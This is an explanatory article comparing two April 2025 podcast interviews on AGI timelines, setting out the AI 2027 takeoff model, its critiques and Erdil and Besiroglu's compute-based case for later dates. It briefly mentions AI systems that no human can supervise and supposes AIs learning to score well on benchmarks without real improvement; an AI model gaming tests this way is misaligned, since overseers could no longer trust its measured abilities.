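# The April 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interviews on AGI timelines: the AI 2027 authors and two forecasters from Epoch AI

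## What were the two interviews?

Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a series of long interviews. On 3 April 2025 he published a conversation with Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027* with others. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people at everything by about the end of 2027. On 17 April Patel published a conversation with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just left the research group Epoch AI and who expected computer-based work to be fully automated in the 2040s. Both conversations last about three hours and discuss when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how fast the world will change around that time. Patel presented the second as a completely different picture of the future from the first.

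Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best people at all of it. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs, which then do the research faster. A software-only intelligence explosion (the guests also say "singularity") is one driven by better software alone, while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. "Compute" means computing power. The AI 2027 authors track the loop with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it.

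### The authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) went online on the day of the first interview. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to machines that no human can supervise. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down. The scenario was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs.

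Alexander's role in the forecast was mainly to help write it. He writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex, and had never appeared on a podcast before. The AI Futures Project, in *About Us*, credits the content to Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and says Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a more engaging style. Alexander told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the team asked him to help with the writing and that he learned a great deal from them. In the interview he mostly argues from history and the general record of forecasts, while Kokotajlo supplies most of the numbers.

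Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. When he resigned, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though he risked losing equity worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the restriction after the press reported the story. Alexander told Patel that the refusal had convinced him Kokotajlo was honest. It is some evidence of honesty, since many people who make AI forecasts have a financial stake in the outcome.

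Kokotajlo's standing as a forecaster comes largely from an August 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* lists developments the post correctly predicted more than a year before ChatGPT: chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through a problem in written steps), inference scaling (using more compute on each answer), sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander called the post almost exactly right, but Kokotajlo thought that was too generous and said he had also got plenty wrong.

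Kokotajlo's own account of how the post ended raises a bigger reservation. He had meant to carry the story through AGI, but when he reached 2027, the automation of research was starting to take off. He found it too confusing to forecast and deleted the chapter. His record is therefore evidence that he is good at extending trends a few years ahead, which is also how his team forecast 2025 and 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about their forecast for 2027. The AI 2027 authors more or less grant this by describing their forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows".

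Kokotajlo worked on AI 2027 with others, including Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch contributed independent estimates, and the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people.

### The forecasters from Epoch AI

Epoch AI uses data to study the course of AI, including how much compute goes into training, what limits its growth, and how fast algorithms improve. Patel introduced Erdil and Besiroglu as having run it. Only Besiroglu was a founder, although the two are commonly described as its two founders. He told Patel that he had been doing research at MIT, where the bureaucracy made it hard to hire people or expand a project, and that he had started Epoch with Jaime Sevilla and others shortly before ChatGPT came out. He said they hired Erdil later. The two had met on a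 Discord server for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, when Besiroglu was doing graduate research in economics at Cambridge and Erdil was a computer science undergraduate in Ankara. Besiroglu thought Erdil knew more about economic growth and its history than almost any of his Cambridge peers.

Together they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. A start-up gains little by announcing that its goal is twenty years away, so their obvious commercial incentive is to give shorter timelines than they do. They do have a commercial incentive to make their other main claim, that automating work across the whole economy would be enormously valuable.

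Patel also has a stake in Mechanize as an angel investor, which he disclosed in his notes to the episode. He had written an essay with the two men about companies staffed by AIs, and Erdil had tutored him in history for a series of lectures on twentieth-century wars. These ties are relevant, but his questions don't seem soft, and he spends most of the first hour telling his guests that their timelines look too long.

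### The host's role

The two pairs never met on air, but Patel argued the opposing side in each interview. With Alexander and Kokotajlo he played the sceptic. He told them that AI laboratories have only 20 or 30 people on the core team that trains their base models, and that if researchers were the bottleneck the companies would be hiring every mathematics PhD from Harvard. He also admitted that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing. Two weeks later he made the case for the explosion to Erdil and Besiroglu, partly in words he had heard from the first pair.

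Patel changed some details from the first interview when he repeated them in the second. Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much they would get done with a thirtieth of their compute. Patel first reported the answer as about a third of their usual progress, then moments later gave a different result, that having a tenth of the compute would reduce progress by a third. He also told what seems to be the same anecdote in both interviews, about a very highly paid researcher who finds AI most useful in areas he does not know well. In the first telling, AI saved the researcher around 24 hours a week in those areas; in the second, it saved him 24 to 36. Anyone can make such slips in conversation, but Kokotajlo was not there to correct the survey figure, or to reply when Erdil objected that one researcher's experience is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole industry had less compute.

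The pairs also spent much of their time on different subjects. By the published timestamps, both interviews have a chapter on the intelligence explosion, which lasts about 25 minutes in the first and 16 in the second. The first pair then spent about 40 minutes on the race with China, nationalisation and misaligned AI. The second pair spent a similar amount of time on explosive growth (Patel's threshold was an economy growing by more than 30% a year) and on whether AIs would form an economy of their own. When one pair seems to have no answer to the other, it is often because Patel didn't ask them for one.

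### The dates side by side

The title of the second interview puts AGI 30 years away, a figure that came from Patel and that neither guest gave. Patel asked when they expected a drop-in remote worker, meaning an AI that can do everything a person does in a job done by computer. Erdil answered, "Maybe for me, that would be around 2045," which was 20 years away. Besiroglu asked whether the question covered everything that can be done remotely or only most of it. Erdil said he meant "literally everything", and Besiroglu told Patel to shade that date by five years or 20%, which brings it forward to 2040 or 2041. Patel then asked why it should take "another 30" years.

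In the first interview, Alexander told Patel that the scenario has AGI arriving in 2027 and potentially superintelligence in 2028. The AI Futures Project explained in a note added to the scenario's website in November 2025 that 2027 was the authors' modal year at publication, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A median here is the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It is later than the mode because AGI could arrive only a little earlier than expected but might arrive decades later.

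The authors' own medians were on record, if not prominently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, and that they left the story in 2027 because it was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander's own median fell in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and he suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland was later still. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median in April 2025 was 2031 for AGI. The same post takes several newspapers to task for treating 2027 as a confident prediction, but it also admits that the authors had not reported their medians very prominently. (Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during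 2025 and, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), part of the way back.)

| Guest | Milestone | Date, as of April 2025 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Alexander, in the scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 | One of the likeliest years; medians later |
| Kokotajlo and Alexander, in the scenario | Superintelligence | 2028, "potentially" | Part of a story built on the modal year |
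| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | Median |
| Alexander | Intelligence explosion | Later 2020s or early 2030s | Median, no single year |
| Erdil | AI that does "literally everything" remote | Around 2045 | Loose guess ("maybe"), no range |
| Besiroglu | The same | About 2040 or 2041 | An adjustment to Erdil's guess, no range |

The rows of the table use different milestones, so comparing the first row with Erdil's makes the disagreement look larger than it is. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* specifies that, with 5% of its compute budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each doing the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast. The definition explicitly excludes choosing which experiments to run. In the scenario,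 OpenBrain keeps its human engineers after March 2027 because the new system still lacks research taste, the skill of picking the right experiments and learning from them. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, includes that skill. Someone could accept the whole first row and still believe that an AI able to do every remote job was a long way off.

The timing was very uncertain even for the coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with FutureSearch alongside the scenario, gives three medians, 2028, 2030 and 2033. Lifland's median was 2030, with a range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Erdil's date falls inside that range, although it was for a much harder milestone. He gave no range, and Patel did not ask for one.

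The dates for superintelligence, by contrast, understate the disagreement, because superintelligence is a higher bar than Erdil's remote worker and the scenario places it about seventeen years before his date for that worker. The fairest comparison with Erdil's date is probably Kokotajlo's median for AGI. The AI Futures Project now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to everything that can be done remotely. In November 2023, Kokotajlo had given 2027 as his median for when 99% of fully remote jobs could be automated. By this comparison, he and Erdil were about seventeen years apart. Lifland and Besiroglu, the nearest members of the two camps, were nine or ten years apart.

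That is still a large gap. Alexander told Patel to think of the AI 2027 timelines as running to 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of research compressed into 2027 and 2028. He was therefore allowing for more remaining work, measured in years of ordinary human effort, than Erdil's 2045 would suggest. His date was early only because he expected AIs to do most of that work, and quickly.

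## How would AI 2027's intelligence explosion work?

To estimate how quickly AIs could get through those decades of research, the AI 2027 authors split the explosion into milestones, as Kokotajlo explained to Patel. For each milestone, they guessed how long people would need to reach the next one without AI help, then divided by how much the AIs available at that point would speed up the research. They added up the results to get the calendar time. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, details the steps, starting from a superhuman coder in March 2027.

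### The chain of milestones

The next milestone after the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher is the superintelligent AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as an AI whose ability is twice as far above that of a leading AI company's best researcher as the best researcher's is above the median researcher's. They measure these gaps in doublings, so if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's. Superintelligence, the last milestone, has to meet a similar standard at every cognitive task.

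Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress five times as fast, so at that pace the step would take just under ten months. But the AIs keep improving along the way, and the multiplier reaches 25 by the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it rises exponentially. If it grows by the same percentage with each unit of work done, then work that would take people W years takes (W/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a) years, where a is the multiplier at the start and b the multiplier at the end. For this step that is 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.61, or 0.4 years, a little under five months.

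| Step | Time for people alone | Progress multiplier | Calendar time by the formula | Median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

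The formula converts 118 years of human work into about ten months. The simulation has a shorter median for the first step because Kokotajlo and Lifland allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo, speaking from memory, gave Patel the same figures of 5 and 25, and said the superintelligent AI researcher's multiplier was probably in the hundreds or maybe 1,000. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the scenario's racing ending, nine months after the superhuman coder. The supplement's median date is April 2028.

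The supplement mainly explains reasoning the team had already done, so it is not an independent check on the story. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the team made the takeoff forecast fairly late, when changing the speed of events in the scenario would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecast did help them space the milestones.

### Where the years of human work come from

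The four-year estimate for the first step combines several guesses about what a superhuman coder might still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments, which people could build in about two years. They give a 30% chance that those environments would take much more compute, so researchers would first have to make the algorithms more efficient, and another 30% chance that there is an unsolved scientific problem, such as how to learn from little data. Either problem would take people around five years to solve. They expect years rather than decades because AI researchers have overcome many such barriers in the past ten years.

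They calculate the 19 years in the next step with a formula. They suppose that by the time an AI matches the company's median researcher, the field has accumulated about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. Another five years' worth produces the superhuman AI researcher, so the total grows by half, from 10 to 15. The jump to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by half two more times. That makes 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, which is 19 more than the 15 already accumulated.

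This result depends heavily on the five. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work out what happens if the earlier jump takes ten years, which doubles the total from 10 to 20. The next jump then takes it to 80, and the gap becomes 60 years instead of 19. If one carries the same change through their formula for the last step, that gap grows to about 560 years. With the multipliers unchanged, the last two steps would take almost two years instead of five and a half months. (The underlying question, how much AIs improve for each doubling of research effort, is a large dispute of its own.)

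The authors give correspondingly wide ranges. Their 80% interval for the 19-year gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years. For the 95-year gap, it runs from 2.4 to a million years, though they think the upper end of that range is probably too high. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. This interval leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treats as known. The forecasters from FutureSearch expected the first two steps to take longer, about six and a half months and a year respectively.

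### Why 100-fold faster coding gives a multiplier of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would speed up the writing of code by something like 100 times. Research as a whole would speed up far less, since someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and work out what they mean. The authors list the ways in which very fast, cheap coding would help with the rest:

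- A company could put all its compute into its most important project for a while, because the chips would no longer wait for the team to finish coding. They estimate a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times.
- Teams could redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale, for another 1.2 to 2 times.
- AIs could catch bugs beforehand and stop failing runs early, for a further 1.2 to 2 times.
- Each experiment could test more things at once, which adds 1.1 to 1.5 times.

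But they apply a small penalty because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The estimates multiply to 5.8, which they round down to 5 after considering what they might have missed. Kokotajlo told Patel that he was not very confident in the figure. To explain it, he imagined superhuman coders in 2017. Researchers would still have had to discover that language models were worth building and that reinforcement learning could improve them, but they might have made these discoveries five times faster.

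When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended this method to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They took their figure of 25 from surveys instead, and they acknowledge that the implausible result is also a reason to lower the multiplier of 5.

### From 5x on algorithms to 2.5x overall

The multiplier of 5 applies to algorithms alone. Kokotajlo told Patel that in the 2017 example overall AI progress would be only about 2.5 times faster, because compute would still be growing at its usual speed. If overall progress is a simple weighted average of the two, with weight w on algorithms, then 5w + (1 − w) = 2.5, so w is 37.5%.

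That weight is lower than the supplement's. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute and the rest to algorithms, which gives an overall speed of 3. They also use a shortcut, halving the algorithmic multiplier to get the overall one, which works well for large multipliers. A multiplier of 25 becomes 12.5, against 13 by the weighted average. Kokotajlo probably applied the shortcut to 5, where it is less accurate and gives 2.5 instead of 3, so the 37.5% seems to come from rounding rather than a considered view about algorithms.

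For the chain of milestones, the right number to divide the years of human work by is still 5, because Kokotajlo and Lifland count only software research in those years and hold training compute fixed throughout. The 2.5 is useful for comparing the explosion with the pace people are used to, which includes compute growth.

### Taste, numbers, speed and compute

Patel, who had pointed out how few researchers the AI companies hire, also cited the old saying that Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers and said that ten Napoleons would not be worth 400,000. Kokotajlo agreed. He said his team assumed massive diminishing returns to having more minds work in parallel, and that the explosion came from other sources.

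He named four inputs to AI research: research taste, the number of researchers, their serial speed (how fast each one thinks and works) and the compute available for experiments. OpenBrain's superhuman coders lack research taste. AI labour enormously increases the number and speed of researchers, but experiments still need chips. Patel asked for a historical case in which one input had far outgrown the others and progress had still been very fast. Kokotajlo, improvising, suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machines and buildings multiplied much faster than people.

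To derive the 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with the leading company's computing power, which they expect to equal about ten million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. They expect the company to use 5% of it to run AI researchers, enough for the equivalent of 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best human researchers. But if everyone in a company works 30 times as fast, each has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own time. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for research at the leading companies, which depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Working 30 times as fast would therefore speed up research about 7 times (30 × 0.22).

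AI 2027 estimates that having 30 times as many researchers would make research only 3 times as fast, a figure based on brainstorming what the extra researchers could do. It estimates that 900 times as much labour (30 × 30) would make research about 21 times as fast. Making every researcher as good as the company's best multiplies that by 2.5, and the copies' shared blind spots cut the result by about half, to 26. A separate survey of five current and former employees of AI companies led to a similar figure of 24 after adjustments, though their raw answers ranged from 1.5 to 20.

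In the scenario, serial speed rises from about 20 to about 90 times human speed. Kokotajlo told Patel that by then further gains in speed barely help, because other things limit research. With hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, the number of workers isn't a limit either, so the remaining limits are taste and compute. The chain holds compute fixed, so nearly all of the multiplier above 25 has to come from better taste.

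The evidence for those gains is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as the best person rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which they attribute 3.25 to taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which turns 25 into 250. Another factor of 8, found in a similar way, makes 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best human researchers are unlikely to be at the limit, since talent shows no sign of levelling off near the top. That suggests there is room above them, but gives little indication of how much. They compare themselves to a caveman wading into the ocean and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

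Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes one way AIs could achieve a speed-up of 2,500 times: they choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and need 25 times less compute for each one. Any of these alone would be a remarkable achievement.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have a good answer to a common objection based on Amdahl's law, which says that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times faster. They reply that this limit holds only if the research consists of the same experiments as before. Suppose running experiments takes half of all research time and never gets faster. An AI that picks much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because each one would yield more information. It is harder to say whether better choices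 can keep making up for scarce compute, which largely determines how high the multiplier can go.

### Patel's other objections

Patel asked why people shouldn't start by giving an intelligence explosion a 0.01% chance and demand extremely strong evidence before treating it as the most likely future. Alexander replied that there is no neutral default. He said people tend to assume that nothing will ever happen, which has been the most consistently wrong prediction. AI has been advancing for years, so anyone who expects it to stop also needs a reason. He added that people already make discoveries perhaps a thousand times faster than in the Palaeolithic. On some models, growth kept accelerating until about 1960, when population growth slowed and the supply of new ideas slowed with it. AIs that do research would remove that limit.

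Patel objected that earlier transitions had been smoother. Alexander thought the economic data were too poor to tell. Kokotajlo said that a change can be both continuous and fast, as in the scenario, where the multiplier climbs without jumps.

These replies are enough to reject a prior of 0.01%, but they don't establish how fast the explosion would be. If AI keeps advancing at its recent pace, it won't produce a century of research in a year. That would require the multipliers and the estimates of human work to be roughly right.

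Patel then argued that a million AIs would need time to learn how to work together. Early humans already had big advantages over other animals, he said, but joint-stock companies and capable states took a very long time to develop. Alexander expected companies to train their AIs to cooperate, and he compared them to ants and bees, which cooperate well because they share their genes and their goals. Kokotajlo added that the AIs could start with human institutions, including a Slack workspace and a hierarchy of roles. Patel said he wasn't worried about whether the AIs would share goals, but he doubted that they would know how to run an organisation of a kind that had never existed. Kokotajlo called this totally reasonable and asked how long Patel thought it would take. When Patel suggested five years, Kokotajlo pointed out that at 50 times human speed this would be 250 years of experience for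 the AIs, which seemed to him more than enough.

The scenario, however, doesn't give the AIs five years. Kokotajlo said it shows their organisation developing over six to eight months, which is 25 to 33 subjective years at the same speed. His own model also suggests that subjective years overstate how much the AIs could get done. If organisational experiments depend on compute as much as AI research does, the discount from the Slack poll turns a 50-fold gain in speed into a gain of about 10, and six to eight months become five to seven useful years. Perhaps those experiments need less compute than AI research. Kokotajlo allowed that the process might take 18 months, or only two.

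Patel also worried that research confined to data centres could lose contact with the outside world. The AIs might need a new kind of data available only by working in the economy, or they might learn to score well on a benchmark without getting better at what it was supposed to measure. Kokotajlo answered that, for AI research, most of the relevant facts are inside the data centre. The AIs could see whether a new architecture works and learn from the results as they go. They could also build new benchmarks and consult people outside. But he conceded that "maybe" the process would go wrong.

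His answer is convincing for questions with a measurable result, such as whether a new method trains a model with less compute, but less so for taste, which is the ability to judge whether a line of research is worth pursuing at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves write that the lack of reliable answers to train on could be a huge obstacle to teaching AIs research skills, though they think whatever worked for coding might work here too.

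### titotal's critique of the starting date

The main published critique of the forecasting concerns the first milestone, the superhuman coder. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under a pseudonym, examines the code that Lifland and Jurkovic used to predict when that milestone would arrive. The code starts from time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

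Lifland and Jurkovic put about 40% of their probability on a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the next about 4. An infinite number of doublings would take 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal found little reason to prefer this curve. Another curve with the same number of parameters fitted the past data equally well and predicted a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

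The code also assumed that AIs would already be speeding up research before the superhuman coder arrived. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that progress had become 66% faster since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%. The critique also criticised how the authors presented their work. They had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but their simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. A graph they had shared widely as the forecast did not come from the model.

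Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one of the arguments for the curve and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. But they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and Lifland's updated models put the chance at roughly 25% to 40%. They also defended using judgement where data were missing, arguing that leaving out important factors would make the forecast worse. They thought their model was still the best of its kind and challenged others to improve on it. In the discussion that followed, Lifland granted that having so many freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust it.

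Titotal's critique is strong as a criticism of the model but much weaker as an argument against early dates. It ends with six curves that could all arguably fit the data, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years or never. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that it demanded too close a match with past data in several places.

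Most of these points don't affect the chain of milestones, because a later superhuman coder would delay the explosion without making it slower. But the chain has the same weakness, since its parameters also came from intuition. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in a disclaimer added to the takeoff supplement that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to do otherwise.

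### The model that replaced it

That same month the team replaced both forecasts with a single model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. The first ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, and the second ends when AI also matches the best human researcher's taste. The third is the intelligence explosion. The model simulates how labour, taste and experiment compute produce progress, and it allows the supply of compute to grow. This simulation replaces the team's earlier guesses about the years of human work between milestones.

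In the new model, AIs speed up research much less before coding is fully automated. The AI Futures Project found that the old timelines model assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much weaker AIs would help. With Lifland's estimates, correcting these early speed-ups delayed the superhuman coder by about two years, the largest part of a five-year shift. Adding experiment compute as an input accounted for about one more year. Lifland had said in June that the early speed-ups seemed reasonable to him, but that he hadn't looked closely at that part of titotal's critique.

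The explosion now depends on whether AIs' taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of the progress multiplier comes sooner than the last, even without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

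A fast takeoff is still possible when taste alone isn't enough, because growing compute and better coding also contribute. The new model gives a 38% chance of going from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as quickly as the AI 2027 model's median of about a year. Takeoff is slower in the new model mostly because the team lowered its estimate of how fast AIs' taste improves, which it now bases on how quickly AIs have passed through the human range at other skills. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusts the new model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff in the coming year.

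## Why did Erdil and Besiroglu say 2045?

In the interview, Besiroglu defended the 2045 date with a simple calculation rather than a simulation. He estimated how many big capabilities AI had gained in the past decade, how much computing power each had taken, and how many were still missing. He called each gain an "unlock."

### Counting unlocks

The calculation starts with training compute, the total computation used to train a model. Besiroglu told Patel that the biggest models of early 2025 had used nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute than AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. He counted about three unlocks over that period: playing complex games such as Go and Dota, mostly between 2015 and 2020, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning along with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is roughly one unlock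 for every three orders of magnitude, or one every three years.

He then asked what an AI would still need before it could do all remote work. He suggested, as examples, coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act autonomously, and full multimodal understanding, which means taking in images, sound and video as well as a person does.

The last input is how much further compute can grow. Based on Epoch AI's research into constraints such as energy and chip production, Besiroglu expected perhaps another three or four orders of magnitude. After that much growth, data centres, power supply and chip factories would be taking a sizeable share of world output. In 2025, Patel put AI's share of the most advanced chip production at about 5%, so giving AI all of that production would multiply its chip supply by 20, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude. The rest of the growth would have to come from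 new factories, better chips and longer training runs.

Neither guest completed the calculation on air. If each unlock takes three orders of magnitude of compute, the remaining compute is enough for one unlock or slightly more, while the three on Besiroglu's list would take nine orders. Counting in years gives a very different answer, because at one unlock every three years, all three would arrive by 2034. One every four years is closer to the past pace, since AlexNet was already more than twelve years old, and that gives 2037. Besiroglu doubted that the old pace could last because it had coincided with growth in compute that was getting harder to sustain.

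2045 is about a decade later than the count in years suggests, but earlier than the count in compute suggests, because on that count two of the three unlocks have to wait for a much larger world economy. The argument is a reason to expect full automation later than the mid-2030s, but it doesn't lead to 2045 or any other particular year.

The argument also depends on what counts as an unlock, which Besiroglu decided in hindsight. He counted Go, chess and Dota as one unlock, and reasoning, coding and mathematics as another. If coding and mathematics each count separately, there were five unlocks in the same period, about one for every two orders of magnitude, and the remaining compute would be enough for two more. The missing capabilities can also be counted differently. Acting as an agent and staying coherent for a long time could turn out to be the same problem, or either could turn out to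 be several.

Three events are also too few to establish a rate. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the first reasoning models about two years later, so the most recent gap was shorter than Besiroglu's average. He also attributes all the progress to hardware, although algorithms were improving too. If algorithms keep improving while hardware progress slows, each further order of magnitude of compute will come with more algorithmic progress than before. Erdil answers that better algorithms depend on having more compute.

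### Where the 20 years comes from

Erdil first told Patel that no existing trend leads to full automation. He said people see fast progress and extrapolate to 2027 or 2030, but can't name the trend they are extending. Extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated, as the economist Robin Hanson likes to do, would put full automation centuries away, which Erdil didn't believe either.

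Nine days after the interview came out, Erdil (2025) published a fuller argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He chose Nvidia's revenue as the most reliable trend available because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells to most of the industry. He then estimated the revenue that would correspond to automating all remote work. Jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of American wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to the world, adjusted for poorer countries having fewer such jobs, and got about $20 trillion.

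If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But Erdil noted that since early 2023 it had grown in a straight line, by about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace, adding $20 trillion would take 250 years. He rejected both extremes and assumed that the growth rate would fall by around 30% with each doubling. He pointed to internet companies, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but, after inflation, at most twice since 2000. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, seven doublings take 26 years.

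Two years of quarterly accounts are too little to show whether growth has become linear, and the $20 trillion threshold affects the forecast even more. That figure is based on the assumption that the chips needed to automate a job cost as much as the worker did. If they cost a tenth as much, the threshold falls to $2 trillion, and the same slowing growth reaches it in about six years.

Erdil thinks AI labour won't be cheap at first, because he expects that AIs will initially need at least as much inference compute (the computing power for running models, as opposed to training them) as the brains of the people they replace. He estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. If chip prices keep falling as they have, $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 operations per second in 20 years, around ten times the capacity of all human brains combined. He bases his median of 20 years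 on this calculation. Reaching 10^26 would require the world's stock of AI compute to grow by 4.4 orders of magnitude from its late-2024 level, slightly more than Besiroglu thought training runs could grow.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites an earlier use of this method by Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, combined this with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Much of the gap between his date and Erdil's is due to Erdil using all human brains for comparison rather than just one.

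Comparing AI with every brain sets a higher bar than Erdil's premise does, because most people don't have remote jobs. If one person in ten did, the AIs would need less than a hundredth of the compute he projects, and at the average growth rate his figures imply, they would have it around 2035. He might reply that AIs could also turn out to be less efficient than brains. He calculated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-sized unit of compute, close to world output per person, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out. He took this as evidence that AIs had no large advantage yet. Even so, his premises allow a wide range of dates. He put the chance of full automation within ten years at around 30%, an estimate he had not mentioned to Patel when he said 2045.

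### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Erdil told Patel that people who expect AGI soon think jobs are simpler than they are. They suppose that a travel agent just books flights and hotels, but booking takes up only a small fraction of the agent's time, so automating it would not automate the job or affect the economy much. When Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer is made up of things like booking a flight, Erdil said this was like saying that everything people do in the world is just moving parts of their bodies, when the hard part is combining those simple movements.

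Researchers have since begun to test AIs on work that is closer to a whole job. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports the results of GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. The test covers 11 fields, from chip design to law, and gives the AI up to eight hours for each task. In the finance tasks, the AI has to find the information it needs among thousands of files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some of the scores in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, but they don't explain the results in law.

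The same unevenness appears within a single occupation, AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models at scale. An AI with these success rates takes over part of a researcher's job but doesn't replace the researcher.

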